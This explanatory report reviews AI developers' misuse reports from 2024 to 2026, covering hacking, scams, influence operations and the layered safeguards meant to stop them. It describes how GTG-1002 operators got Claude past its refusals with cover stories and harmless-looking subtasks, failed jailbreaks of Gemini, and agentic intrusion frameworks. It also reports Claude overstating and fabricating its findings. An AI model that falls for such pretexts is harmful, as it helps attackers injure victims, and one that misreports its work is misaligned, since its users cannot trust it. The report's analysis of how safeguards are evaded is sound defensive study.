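# What AI developers' misuse reports show about safeguards and capability

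## What are developers' misuse reports, and what can they say about safeguards?

A misuse report is an AI developer's published account of people it caught using its models to do harm. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) all publish them every few months. Security specialists also call them threat-intelligence reports, a term from the older practice of tracking hacking groups and publishing the findings. Most consist of case studies that describe who the people seem to have been, what they asked the model for, what they did with the answers as far as the developer could find out, and how the developer responded. These people, known as "threat actors", include government hackers, romance scammers, lone criminals and the staff of influence operations, which are campaigns to sway opinion while hiding who runs them.

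OpenAI began publishing misuse reports in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), a short account of hackers with links to governments. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI lab to publish such reports. Models have since improved a great deal. The early cases were mostly chat use, in which a person gets an answer from the model and has to act on it themselves. By September 2026, most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved agentic use, in which the model ran tools and took many steps by itself, while people picked the targets and reviewed what was stolen.

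As models grow more capable, do real attackers get more from them, or do stronger safeguards prevent that? A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, and capability means what a model can do without safeguards. Suppose a new model could, without safeguards, help a swindler write convincing letters in ten more languages. More people will receive convincing letters unless the developer tightens its safeguards enough to stop the swindler from using the new ability.

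An investigator sees the combined effect of the model's ability, the safeguards and the scammer's own skill, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the safeguards. If scammers' results stay level over several generations of models, the safeguards may have offset the models' gains in ability. It may also be that the new abilities were no use to scammers, or that the more ambitious scammers moved to another company's model, where this developer no longer sees them.

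### From detection to publication

The teams behind the reports work rather like a bank's fraud department. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about its team, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share.

Leads come from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity to work out what the person wanted and how they went about it. The activity can reveal a lot because people paste their working material into chatbots. One Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), this slip helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

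Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts, and Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows". The evidence is often insufficient. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Korean-speaking operators whose language, active hours and interests were all consistent with North Korea, but OpenAI itself declined to attribute the activity to the country. Developers can help one another with attribution, as when a report from Anthropic allowed OpenAI to connect an influence operation on Claude to an actor that OpenAI had caught the year before.

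Anthropic uses "disrupt" to mean banning the accounts. Its team then uses what it found to change automated filters, policies and product safeguards. Google describes a similar process, in which its AI lab, Google DeepMind, uses the cases to adjust both the filters and the model. The last step is sharing findings with governments, industry partners or the public, which Anthropic does only "when relevant". Outsiders can read about a case only after it has passed through every earlier step, so the published cases are a selection and may not be representative.

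Google can also report attacks that used another developer's model, because it has evidence from victims as well as from Gemini. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Gemini activity, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that organizations call in after a break-in. In one case, Google judged with high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit an unknown software flaw, and that the AI was probably not Gemini.

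### Four layers of safeguard

A would-be attacker first meets access limits, which determine who may use a developer's models and sometimes which ones. OpenAI, for instance, blocks use from China and North Korea. The model itself may also decline a request because its developer trained it to, which is called a refusal. Classifiers are separate automated systems that read requests or answers and flag or block some of them. The last safeguard is banning the attacker's account.

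A ban therefore always follows at least one failure, because the account holder had already got past the access limits. If the model gave them something they could use, the request had also got past the refusals and classifiers. Those inner layers held only if the model refused everything that mattered, in which case the published case records a failed attempt. A classifier that fails to block an answer may still raise the flag that leads to the ban.

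OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) has examples of nearly all of this. It concerns two clusters of accounts, both probably run from China. The operators got around the access limit by using VPNs, which disguise a user's location. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it did write comments that blamed data centers for high electricity bills and read like any citizen's opinion. When one user asked it to propose a system for watching online opinion, it gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but left out how to collect the data for surveillance. OpenAI then banned the accounts. These mixed results make it hard to reach a single verdict on whether the safeguards worked.

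The electricity comments belong to what OpenAI calls the gray zone, requests that could be innocent or not depending on who is asking. Examples include translating a text, repairing code and building a website. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, yet a Russian-speaking malware developer had collected pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves and had probably assembled them elsewhere. Stricter refusals might have stopped some of this, but they would also have turned away ordinary programmers. OpenAI instead looks for patterns in how an actor behaves over time. That is sensible, but it relies heavily on bans, which take effect after the models have already answered.

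Attackers can also use someone else's credentials, and access limits that check who the customer is do little to stop them. Anthropic found that one group of extortionists had stolen AI access keys, the strings of characters that let a company's software use a paid model account. An attacker then used one of the stolen keys for about three weeks.

### What field cases add to laboratory tests

Developers and outside testers usually measure a model's capability in a laboratory, by giving it a set of problems or a simulated computer network to break into and recording how far it gets. These tests have a great advantage over misuse reports because testers can give successive models the same task and compare their scores. But the testers choose the goal, and the model works on a practice target.

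Field cases involve motivated people who have real targets, try again after a refusal, and adapt. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its text, apparently because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of machine writing. People who misuse models also make mistakes that a test designer might not think of. A Chinese-speaking group that OpenAI caught had the model polish the tone of its phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other access) but left implausible contact details in the signature.

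In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), OpenAI observed that threat actors typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other traditional tools, and may use different models at different stages. Sometimes the model does only a modest share of the work. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) described a sham research center in Latin America whose publications were largely the original work of local employees, who apparently did not know that Russians were running it. Testing ChatGPT alone would reveal little about how such an operation performs.

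Field evidence is most useful when it links a conversation to what the user did afterwards. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group, labelled UNC6418, that used Gemini to search for particular email addresses and account credentials. Google soon saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. Developers often can't trace misuse this far. OpenAI could not verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer who used ChatGPT did outside it, and as early as May 2024 SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted the company's admission that it does not always know how content from its products is distributed.

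Field cases also lack a comparison group. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with the model than without it, but no one can observe the same gang attacking the same company both with and without AI. Developers have to estimate uplift, and they use different criteria. Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth. In its October 2025 cases, OpenAI asked whether the model had given actors abilities they could not have got from public sources. If a gang does its old work five times as fast, the uplift is large by Anthropic's criteria and zero by OpenAI's. One company could therefore report "no novel capabilities" and the other serious uplift for the same event.

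### How far did the attacker get?

Developers use different terms, so this report places every case on a simpler, four-level success ladder. The example at each level is invented.

1. An answer obtained. A man who wants to break into a shop's network asks a chatbot what a firewall does and gets a fair explanation. He has learned something and has nothing he can use.
2. A usable product. A fraud ring gets a model to write forty messages from a made-up parcel company, in good Portuguese. The texts are ready and nobody has sent one.
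3. A completed step of an operation. A receptionist at a dental clinic types her password into a fake login page that a model helped to build. The clinic's IT firm resets the password that afternoon, before the thief tries it.
4. Harm to a victim. A widower sends $9,000 to a woman who doesn't exist. A model wrote her letters.

The ladder ranks cases by outcome, not by uplift, which is how much the model added to what people could already do. The person who swindled the widower may have been able to write the letters without help, while the fraud ring may have known no Portuguese. The ladder also doesn't account for scale, so one emptied savings account and a million stolen records are both at level four.

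Propaganda is harder to place on the ladder than theft. Publishing the posts completes a step, but they cause harm only if real people see them and that makes some difference. OpenAI rated its June 2026 cases Category One on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations by how far they spread. Category One means activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading beyond it, which is level three on the ladder.

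An AI developer that can see only its own platform can establish only the minimum level a misuse case reached. For example, the Russian-speaking malware developer got working code from ChatGPT, which is level two, but it is unknown whether the code was used to steal anyone's password.

The word "disrupted", which appears throughout these reports, needs care for the same reason. It means that the developer banned the accounts, but not necessarily before they did harm. Anthropic applies it to every case in its September 2026 report, including that of intruders who had already copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and put it on a public website to force a ransom. The ban cut off their access to Claude but did not recover the data. Elsewhere the same word covers much earlier interventions. When Google discovered the software flaw that the criminals planned to exploit,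 it alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack altogether.

### The main reports

OpenAI's first reports each covered one kind of harm. The February 2024 report was about hackers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) was about propagandists. Starting with OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), each report covered several kinds of harm. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had ten cases, from hacking to fake job offers, and came three months after the previous update, as noted in Virtualization Review's *Malware, Scams, Influence Ops* (2025). The last mixed report in the table, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), dates from February 2026.

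Narrower reports followed. After the China-linked campaigns of June, OpenAI reported a scam operation in Cambodia, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered in early August. It also reported a Russian influence campaign, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Around the start of October, OpenAI disclosed an attempt at distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that the attempt involved more than 15,000 accounts. A week later, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

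Google began publishing misuse reports in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* and has continued with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The tracker's two latest editions, from September and November 2026, explicitly include other companies' tools. CyberInsider reported that the September edition drew on Mandiant's investigations and on Google's threat-actor tracking and platform defenses. Anthropic published case reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, and a study of 832 banned accounts in June 2026.

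| Developer | Published | Activity covered | Harm areas | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feb 2024 | to Feb 2024 | state-linked hacking | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | preceding three months | influence operations | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | from Jan 2024 | hacking, influence operations | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | Feb 2025 | to Feb 2025 | influence operations, scams, hacking, surveillance | OpenAI's |
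| OpenAI | June 2025 | preceding three months | hacking, influence operations, scams, fake jobs | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | from June 2025 | hacking, scams, surveillance, influence operations | OpenAI's, some others |
| OpenAI | Feb 2026 | to Feb 2026 | scams, targeting of individuals, influence operations | OpenAI's, some others |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | from late 2025 | influence operations | ChatGPT |
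| OpenAI | Aug 2026 (two) | to Aug 2026 | scams; influence operations | ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | Oct 2026 (two) | to Oct 2026 | distillation; influence operations | ChatGPT |
| Google | Jan 2025 | to Jan 2025 | hacking, influence operations | Gemini |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Nov 2025 | 2025 | hacking, malware that calls on AI, criminal AI tools | Gemini, Qwen |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Feb 2026 | Oct–Dec 2025 | hacking, influence operations, distillation | mainly Gemini |
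| Google Threat Intelligence Group | May 2026 | from Feb 2026 | hacking, influence operations, attacks on AI software | Gemini, others |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Sept 2026 | to Sept 2026 | hacking, including with agents | Gemini, others |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Nov 2026 | to Nov 2026 | hacking with agents | Gemini, others |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | to Mar 2025 | influence operations, fraud, hacking | Claude |
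| Anthropic | Aug 2025 | to Aug 2025 | hacking, extortion, fraud | Claude |
| Anthropic | Nov 2025 | autumn 2025 | state-linked hacking with agents | Claude |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | to June 2026 | study of 832 banned accounts | Claude |
| Anthropic | Sept 2026 | Dec 2025–Aug 2026 | hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, weapons, distillation | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus; one distillation case on a stronger model |

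None of the 2026 OpenAI reports in the table is mainly about hacking, so that year's evidence on hackers comes mostly from Google and Anthropic. The companies also count in different units. OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks" by October 2024 and had reported on over 40 "networks" by October 2025, while the distillation campaign alone involved thousands of accounts. Anthropic warns that its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

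The models column has the least information, which makes it hard to compare successive models. OpenAI's June 2026 report names no model version. Google could identify the model behind some pieces of malware because the attackers had written its name into the code. Two of these programs used Gemini's Flash line of faster, cheaper models, and a third used a version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points to safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found none if attackers had considered the older models good enough, or if it had missed the attackers who used the newer ones.

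## What did the reports of 2024 and early 2025 find?

On February 14, 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that five government-linked hacking groups had been using OpenAI's models. Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon were Chinese, Crimson Sandstorm was Iranian, and Emerald Sleet was North Korean. Forest Blizzard belonged to Russian military intelligence. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified.

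The hackers mostly used the models for routine work, which OpenAI described as looking up public information, translating, finding coding errors and basic coding. Forest Blizzard researched satellites and radar, possibly in connection with the war in Ukraine. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Crimson Sandstorm used a model to write phishing emails. One was disguised as a message from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built.

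A ready-to-send email is level two on the success ladder, and no case in the disclosure clearly went higher. Microsoft reported that the joint research found no significant attacks using the models. Microsoft also recorded one refusal, when Salmon Typhoon asked for help with potentially malicious code.

OpenAI and outside security experts had earlier tested GPT-4, the company's flagship model at the time. OpenAI judged from those tests that the model offered hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public tools that didn't use AI. It said the five groups' activity was consistent with the results.

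Microsoft had found the groups by watching the infrastructure of hackers it already tracked, and it passed the leads to OpenAI. The groups were experienced. Salmon Typhoon, for example, had operated on and off for more than a decade and probably learned little from a chatbot's explanations of error messages.

### Propaganda that hardly anyone saw

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), published three months later, describes five propaganda operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. All five had published material written with OpenAI's models, which is level three, but none had found much of an audience. On the humor site 9GAG, a typical post by the Russian campaign Doppelganger got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. Some posts by the Chinese network Spamouflage appeared to have had no viewers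 except OpenAI's investigators. No operation scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, the category for operations that are active on several platforms but don't reach real communities.

The models refused some of these operators' requests, including Doppelganger's request for cartoons of European politicians. A model also refused to give the Israeli operation, run by a political campaign firm, personal information about people who had commented on a trade union organization. Another Russian network carelessly published some of the model's refusal messages online.

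OpenAI's next report, *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024), came out after the release of GPT-4o. It presents eleven case studies, eight of them about propaganda, spam and other deception. In the case that spread furthest, someone on X posted a hoax error message that appeared to come from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credits. ChatGPT had not written the message, but posts about it drew thousands of retweets.

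Another network, which OpenAI named A2Z, often praised the government of Azerbaijan. It used AI to run about 150 known accounts on X and Facebook, a scale that OpenAI thought would once have required a large team, but its typical posts on X got fewer than ten reactions. After OpenAI banned the operators in early June, the accounts stopped posting for weeks. Some resumed in late August with posts that again looked machine-written, though not by OpenAI's models, so the operators had apparently found another supplier.

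The propaganda that spread furthest in this period reached Category Four, a breakout into mainstream media. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a probably Chinese actor had used ChatGPT to produce Spanish articles critical of the United States, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador then published. The actor may have paid for the space, since one article was labeled "sponsored" and the actor had also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a news organization. ChatGPT made the articles easier to produce, but it probably did little to get them published.

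In June 2025 OpenAI published ten cases, four of them of likely Chinese origin. Six involved influence operations, wholly or in part, and OpenAI rated five of those One or Two. The sixth, a Chinese network, had two TikTok videos with a total of 25,000 likes. The network had generated 220 comments for one of the videos, more than the 199 it displayed, so OpenAI made its rating of Three provisional and warned that the likes might also be fake.

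### What hackers asked for

All three hacking cases in the October 2024 report began with a tip from outside. SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, was sending malware to OpenAI employees while using ChatGPT for research and scripting, but email filters kept the messages out of their inboxes. CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment. A second Iranian group wanted help debugging Android spyware that was still in development. It was also building a tool to collect details about Instagram users' followers, and seems to have tried it on a journalist critical of the Iranian government.

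OpenAI saw no "meaningful breakthroughs" in the ability to create new malware or build viral audiences. It listed many of the hackers' questions but few of the answers, and described no refusals in these cases.

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) gives more detail about failed attempts. It covers government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries, and a spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Iranian groups used Gemini the most. They researched defense organizations, looked up known software flaws and prepared phishing material, some of it tailored to an American defense organization. Russian hackers used Gemini much less, mainly for coding, including converting existing malware into another programming language. These are products at level two. Google also described research on targets and help for hackers already inside a network, but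 did not tie Gemini's answers to a particular break-in.

Some of these users tried to jailbreak Gemini, that is, to get around its safety training with prompts. They added their own requests to publicly available jailbreak prompts, or simply repeated the same request. According to Google, these attempts failed. One group asked for a program to knock websites offline and abandoned the session when Gemini refused. Gemini had earlier written some harmless-looking conversion code for the same group but refused to write the same code in a different scripting language, a distinction that may have been arbitrary.

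OpenAI described the most successful malware developer in these reports in June 2025. The Russian-speaking actor used ChatGPT to improve malware one small request at a time, and spread it disguised as a popular add-on for video games. OpenAI thought the malware was probably live, though not widespread, and got the site that hosted it to take it down. The case is at level three because the actor released the malware, but OpenAI could not show that anyone had lost a password. It called the malware's abilities "not particularly novel" and also found no new abilities among two China-linked groups in the same report.

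### Paying victims and a novice

The clearest signs of harm came from ordinary fraud. In February 2025 OpenAI described a romance scam, apparently run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT mainly to translate their chats with targets, who were men over 40 and often doctors. Some of the chats mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, so OpenAI inferred that at least some targets had lost money. In June it reported a scam that offered implausibly high pay for trivial online tasks and then charged people to collect their earnings. The evidence of harm in that case included victims demanding refunds. Both cases probably reached level four.

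Anthropic's first report in this series, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), does not fit neatly with the others. It is dated March but was published in April, and it presents four cases. In one, a level-three case, a commercial influence service had Claude decide when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though nothing went viral. Another case involved recruitment fraud, and a third involved an attempt to get into security cameras.

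In the fourth case, a person with little coding skill used Claude to develop malware that would normally require an expert to write. The person started with a simple script generator and ended with a full program designed to evade security software. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone used the malware, and it could not confirm success in the fraud and camera cases. It said its safety measures had prevented many harmful outputs, but it did not describe a refusal in any of the four cases.

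| Report | Cases or groups | Model or product named | Highest level reached | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, Feb 2024 | 5 groups | GPT-4 | 2 | One, for potentially malicious code |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | 5 operations | DALL-E 3 for images; text model not given | 3 | Images of politicians, personal information |
| OpenAI, Oct 2024 | 11 case studies | GPT-4o | 3 | None described |
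| Google, Jan 2025 | Groups from more than 20 countries | Gemini app | 2 | Several; jailbreaks failed |
| OpenAI, Feb 2025 | 8 cases | ChatGPT | 4, probably | Some, to suspected North Korean hackers |
| Anthropic, Apr 2025 | 4 cases | Claude | 3 | None described case by case |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 cases | ChatGPT | 4, probably | None described; one group got only general answers about attack tools |

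The highest level rises from two to four in 16 months, mostly because OpenAI changed what it chose to cover, rather than because attackers made progress. Level four first appears when the reports start covering scams, and a scammer who needs a translator could have used a much older model. Going by release dates, the attackers in the 2025 reports probably had GPT-4o or OpenAI's early reasoning models, Gemini 1.5, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

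### How good was the evidence for "no new abilities"?

By early 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had reached much the same conclusion, that attackers were doing familiar work faster and in larger quantities with AI but had gained no new abilities. Fortune (2025) highlighted Google's finding that state hackers had not used AI to discover unknown software flaws or invent new kinds of attack.

The conclusion is best supported for propaganda, because its results are public. Investigators could match text from ChatGPT to posts on X or Facebook and count the reactions. They could also make a rough comparison within Spamouflage, since some of its accounts mixed AI-written comments with posts in clumsy, apparently human English. Neither kind drew many readers. The network had struggled to reach real people since at least 2019, and better English evidently did not fix that. The counts are incomplete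 because platforms had already removed some of the accounts, but they are still evidence of what the propaganda achieved.

For hacking, the developers had much less evidence of outcomes. OpenAI's investigators checked whether the help its model gave a hacker was also available from public sources. That is a reasonable test of an answer, but it doesn't show what happened next on the target's network. The developers could see outcomes mainly when attackers targeted the developers themselves. OpenAI knew that its filters had stopped SweetSpecter's emails, and Google could say that attackers were not getting better at bypassing its own products' defenses. A break-in at a water utility through a default password would not have appeared in either company's data unless someone reported it.

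The claim about speed is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI reported that AI had cut some of its own investigators' work from days to minutes, but it gave no such figure for any attacker. A scammer with a machine translator probably works faster than one with a dictionary, though nobody measured by how much.

The novice in Anthropic's report gained nothing by OpenAI's standard, which compares AI's help with what anyone can find in public. Skilled people already knew how to write such malware, though the ability was new to the novice. Google acknowledged that AI could help less skilled attackers build tools more quickly. But its study, like the first one by Microsoft and OpenAI, looked at established, government-backed groups, so neither was likely to find many beginners.

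### Weak models or working safeguards?

Some misuse fell short for reasons that had little to do with safeguards or model capability. Propagandists got all the text they wanted but had no readers, because they lacked a way to reach an audience.

Weak models are a good explanation for cases in which the model helped but the help was ordinary. Code that ChatGPT agreed to debug remained rudimentary, and a refusal cannot explain that. OpenAI's laboratory results also support this explanation. Its tests had found GPT-4 to be of limited use to hackers, and its assessment of GPT-4o found no material advance in exploiting real software flaws.

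Safeguards are the better explanation where the model refused. The simplest example is Doppelganger's failure to get cartoons from DALL-E 3, which could draw politicians but which OpenAI had designed to decline requests that named one. Safeguards also explain Gemini's refusals, but the users there pasted in well-known jailbreaks and left when they failed, so these cases don't show how the safeguards would have handled more persistent users.

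Each explanation affects the evidence for the other. If a model refuses the most dangerous requests, its remaining answers will look unimpressive however capable it is. A refusal also prevents nothing if the model couldn't have done the job anyway. To tell the explanations apart, one would need to know what the same model would have answered with its safeguards off, which the developers did not publish for the requests in their cases. They also did not say how many requests the models refused and how many they answered. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI grouped both outcomes together, writing that the replies to suspected North Korean hackers "either did not offer any novel capability or were refusals".

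In August, Anthropic (2025) judged that a malware seller appeared to depend on Claude for working malware, and in November Google (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to using AI-enabled malware in live operations. Safeguards seem unlikely to have become looser in the meantime, so the limits of the earlier models probably explain a good part of why the earlier reports found less serious misuse.

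## What changed when attackers used models as agents in 2025?

A hacker using a chatbot asks it for a command, pastes the command into their own computer, and runs it. They then paste the output back into the chat to find out what it means, or to get a fix if the command failed. The model never connects to the victim's network, and the person's speed limits how fast the attack can proceed.

A coding agent, which is a model with access to a computer's command line, does these steps itself. It can run a program, read the output, decide what to run next, and keep going for hours. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to write and test software. An attacker can use one to search a network, sort through copied files and keep notes on what worked. One person can also run several agents at once, each against a different victim.

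In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how attackers' use of models changed in 2025. In March, they were still copying and pasting from a chatbot to build malware and phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group was using it for most of the work in a spying campaign.

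### The August cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have hit at least 17 organizations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak spots, helped with break-ins as they happened, and reworked the criminal's malware when antivirus software caught it. The criminal had given it a file of preferred methods, but it also made some of its own decisions about how to get in and which data to take. It read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote the ransom notes. The ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

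This case is at level four on the success ladder because stolen medical records and Social Security numbers harm people whether or not anyone pays. Scams had probably reached that level before, but the model mostly translated messages in those, while here it did much of the breaking in. Anthropic did not report whether any victim paid, and it described the attacks as "potentially affecting" the 17 organizations.

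A Chinese hacking operation used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam. It appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers and government databases, with Claude as a technical adviser and programmer at almost every stage. Anthropic's investigators found it by actively looking for threats, or "ad hoc threat hunting," and the company set up automatic detection for such activity only afterwards.

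Two other August cases involved people who seemed unable to do the work themselves. In one, a seller in Britain, GTG-5004, had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control console cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller claimed the products were for education and research only. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or the evasion features without Claude. The finished product puts this case at level two, and Anthropic offered no evidence of a buyer or a victim.

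North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies. Their salaries help pay for the country's weapons programs. The government used to train such workers for years at places like Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many it could deploy. The people Anthropic caught apparently could not write basic code or a professional email in English by themselves. In Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions, one worker asks what a smiley means and another doesn't understand a message about a picnic. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job. This case is probably level four because companies paid impostors, although Anthropic says the employers were satisfied with the work.

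Neither the ransomware nor the job fraud required an agent. The evidence that the people behind them depended on Claude is also weaker than it looks, because chat logs only record what someone asked for. A person who asked Claude to do everything may have been able to do the work but wanted to save time.

There is some outside evidence for two smaller cases. A Russian-speaking developer wrote malware with Claude, and within two hours samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files. The submissions came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, so the malware may already have reached victims. In the other case, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just opened, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The group's campaign continued without Claude and, according to outside researchers, compromised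 more than 140 victims.

### GTG-1002

The most autonomous case of the year appeared in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how GTG-1002, a group Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state, targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but gave no exact number. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath in December 2025 that most attempts failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

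The operators first built a framework, a program that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. A person then entered a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and stopped for approval. Once a person approved, it broke in, collected passwords, moved on to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The tools were mostly open-source programs that security professionals also use.

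Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a blog post, it said that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic based the percentage on the pace of activity, the number of requests and other patterns, but did not define a unit of work. The estimate apparently excludes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system and a job for humans, so it is best understood as Claude's share of the work once an attack was running.

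Anthropic also corrected the blog post a day after publication, changing the peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second." The corrected rate is far slower, but still faster than a person can type.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and by giving Claude tasks that each looked harmless alone. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that month that similar cover stories sometimes got past Gemini's refusals too. People who protect networks routinely ask for help finding weaknesses in them, so flagging every such request, as Representative Seth Magaziner suggested at the hearing, would also flag legitimate work.

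One of Anthropic's detection systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Staff then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as they found them. The response came too late to prevent the handful of break-ins, and the operators may already have passed their access to other teams.

Claude's unreliability also held the attackers back. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which used up some of the time they had saved. Because this obstacle was a weakness of the model rather than a safeguard, it may shrink as models improve.

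### The dispute over the report

Security researchers began raising doubts within a day. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses used in an attack, that let other defenders check whether the same intruders have entered their systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender called the claims bold and speculative and said that Anthropic had not supplied evidence others could verify. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed them as a "marketing stunt," according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

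Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Graham later testified that Anthropic had taken steps to share them with other leading AI developers. Some outsiders can therefore check parts of the account, but the public cannot. Anthropic also didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't ask them what happened. MITRE, an American nonprofit, added the campaign to its widely used catalog of hacking techniques, but the entries cite Anthropic's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

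Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted a comparison with ordinary tools. Nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard software could have done just as well. This is probably the most important objection for estimating uplift. Hackers have long had automated scanners that work faster than any person, so high speed is weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic estimates that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people, though Graham called that estimate preliminary. The better evidence of a real gain is that Claude read through a technology company's databases and picked out the proprietary information, which an ordinary scanner can't do.

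Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else can. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* gives some reason for surprise. It cites a study from earlier in 2025, by Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, in which virtually no popular model could attack a network of several machines on its own. The hackers may have done better because they had newer models or because they had put a lot of work into their framework.

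The link to China was also disputed. The Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement, and The Record noted that Anthropic had not explained the attribution. Klein then said that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would want. He also said the operators kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Working hours are weak evidence, because many people in Asia share them. The overlap in infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it.

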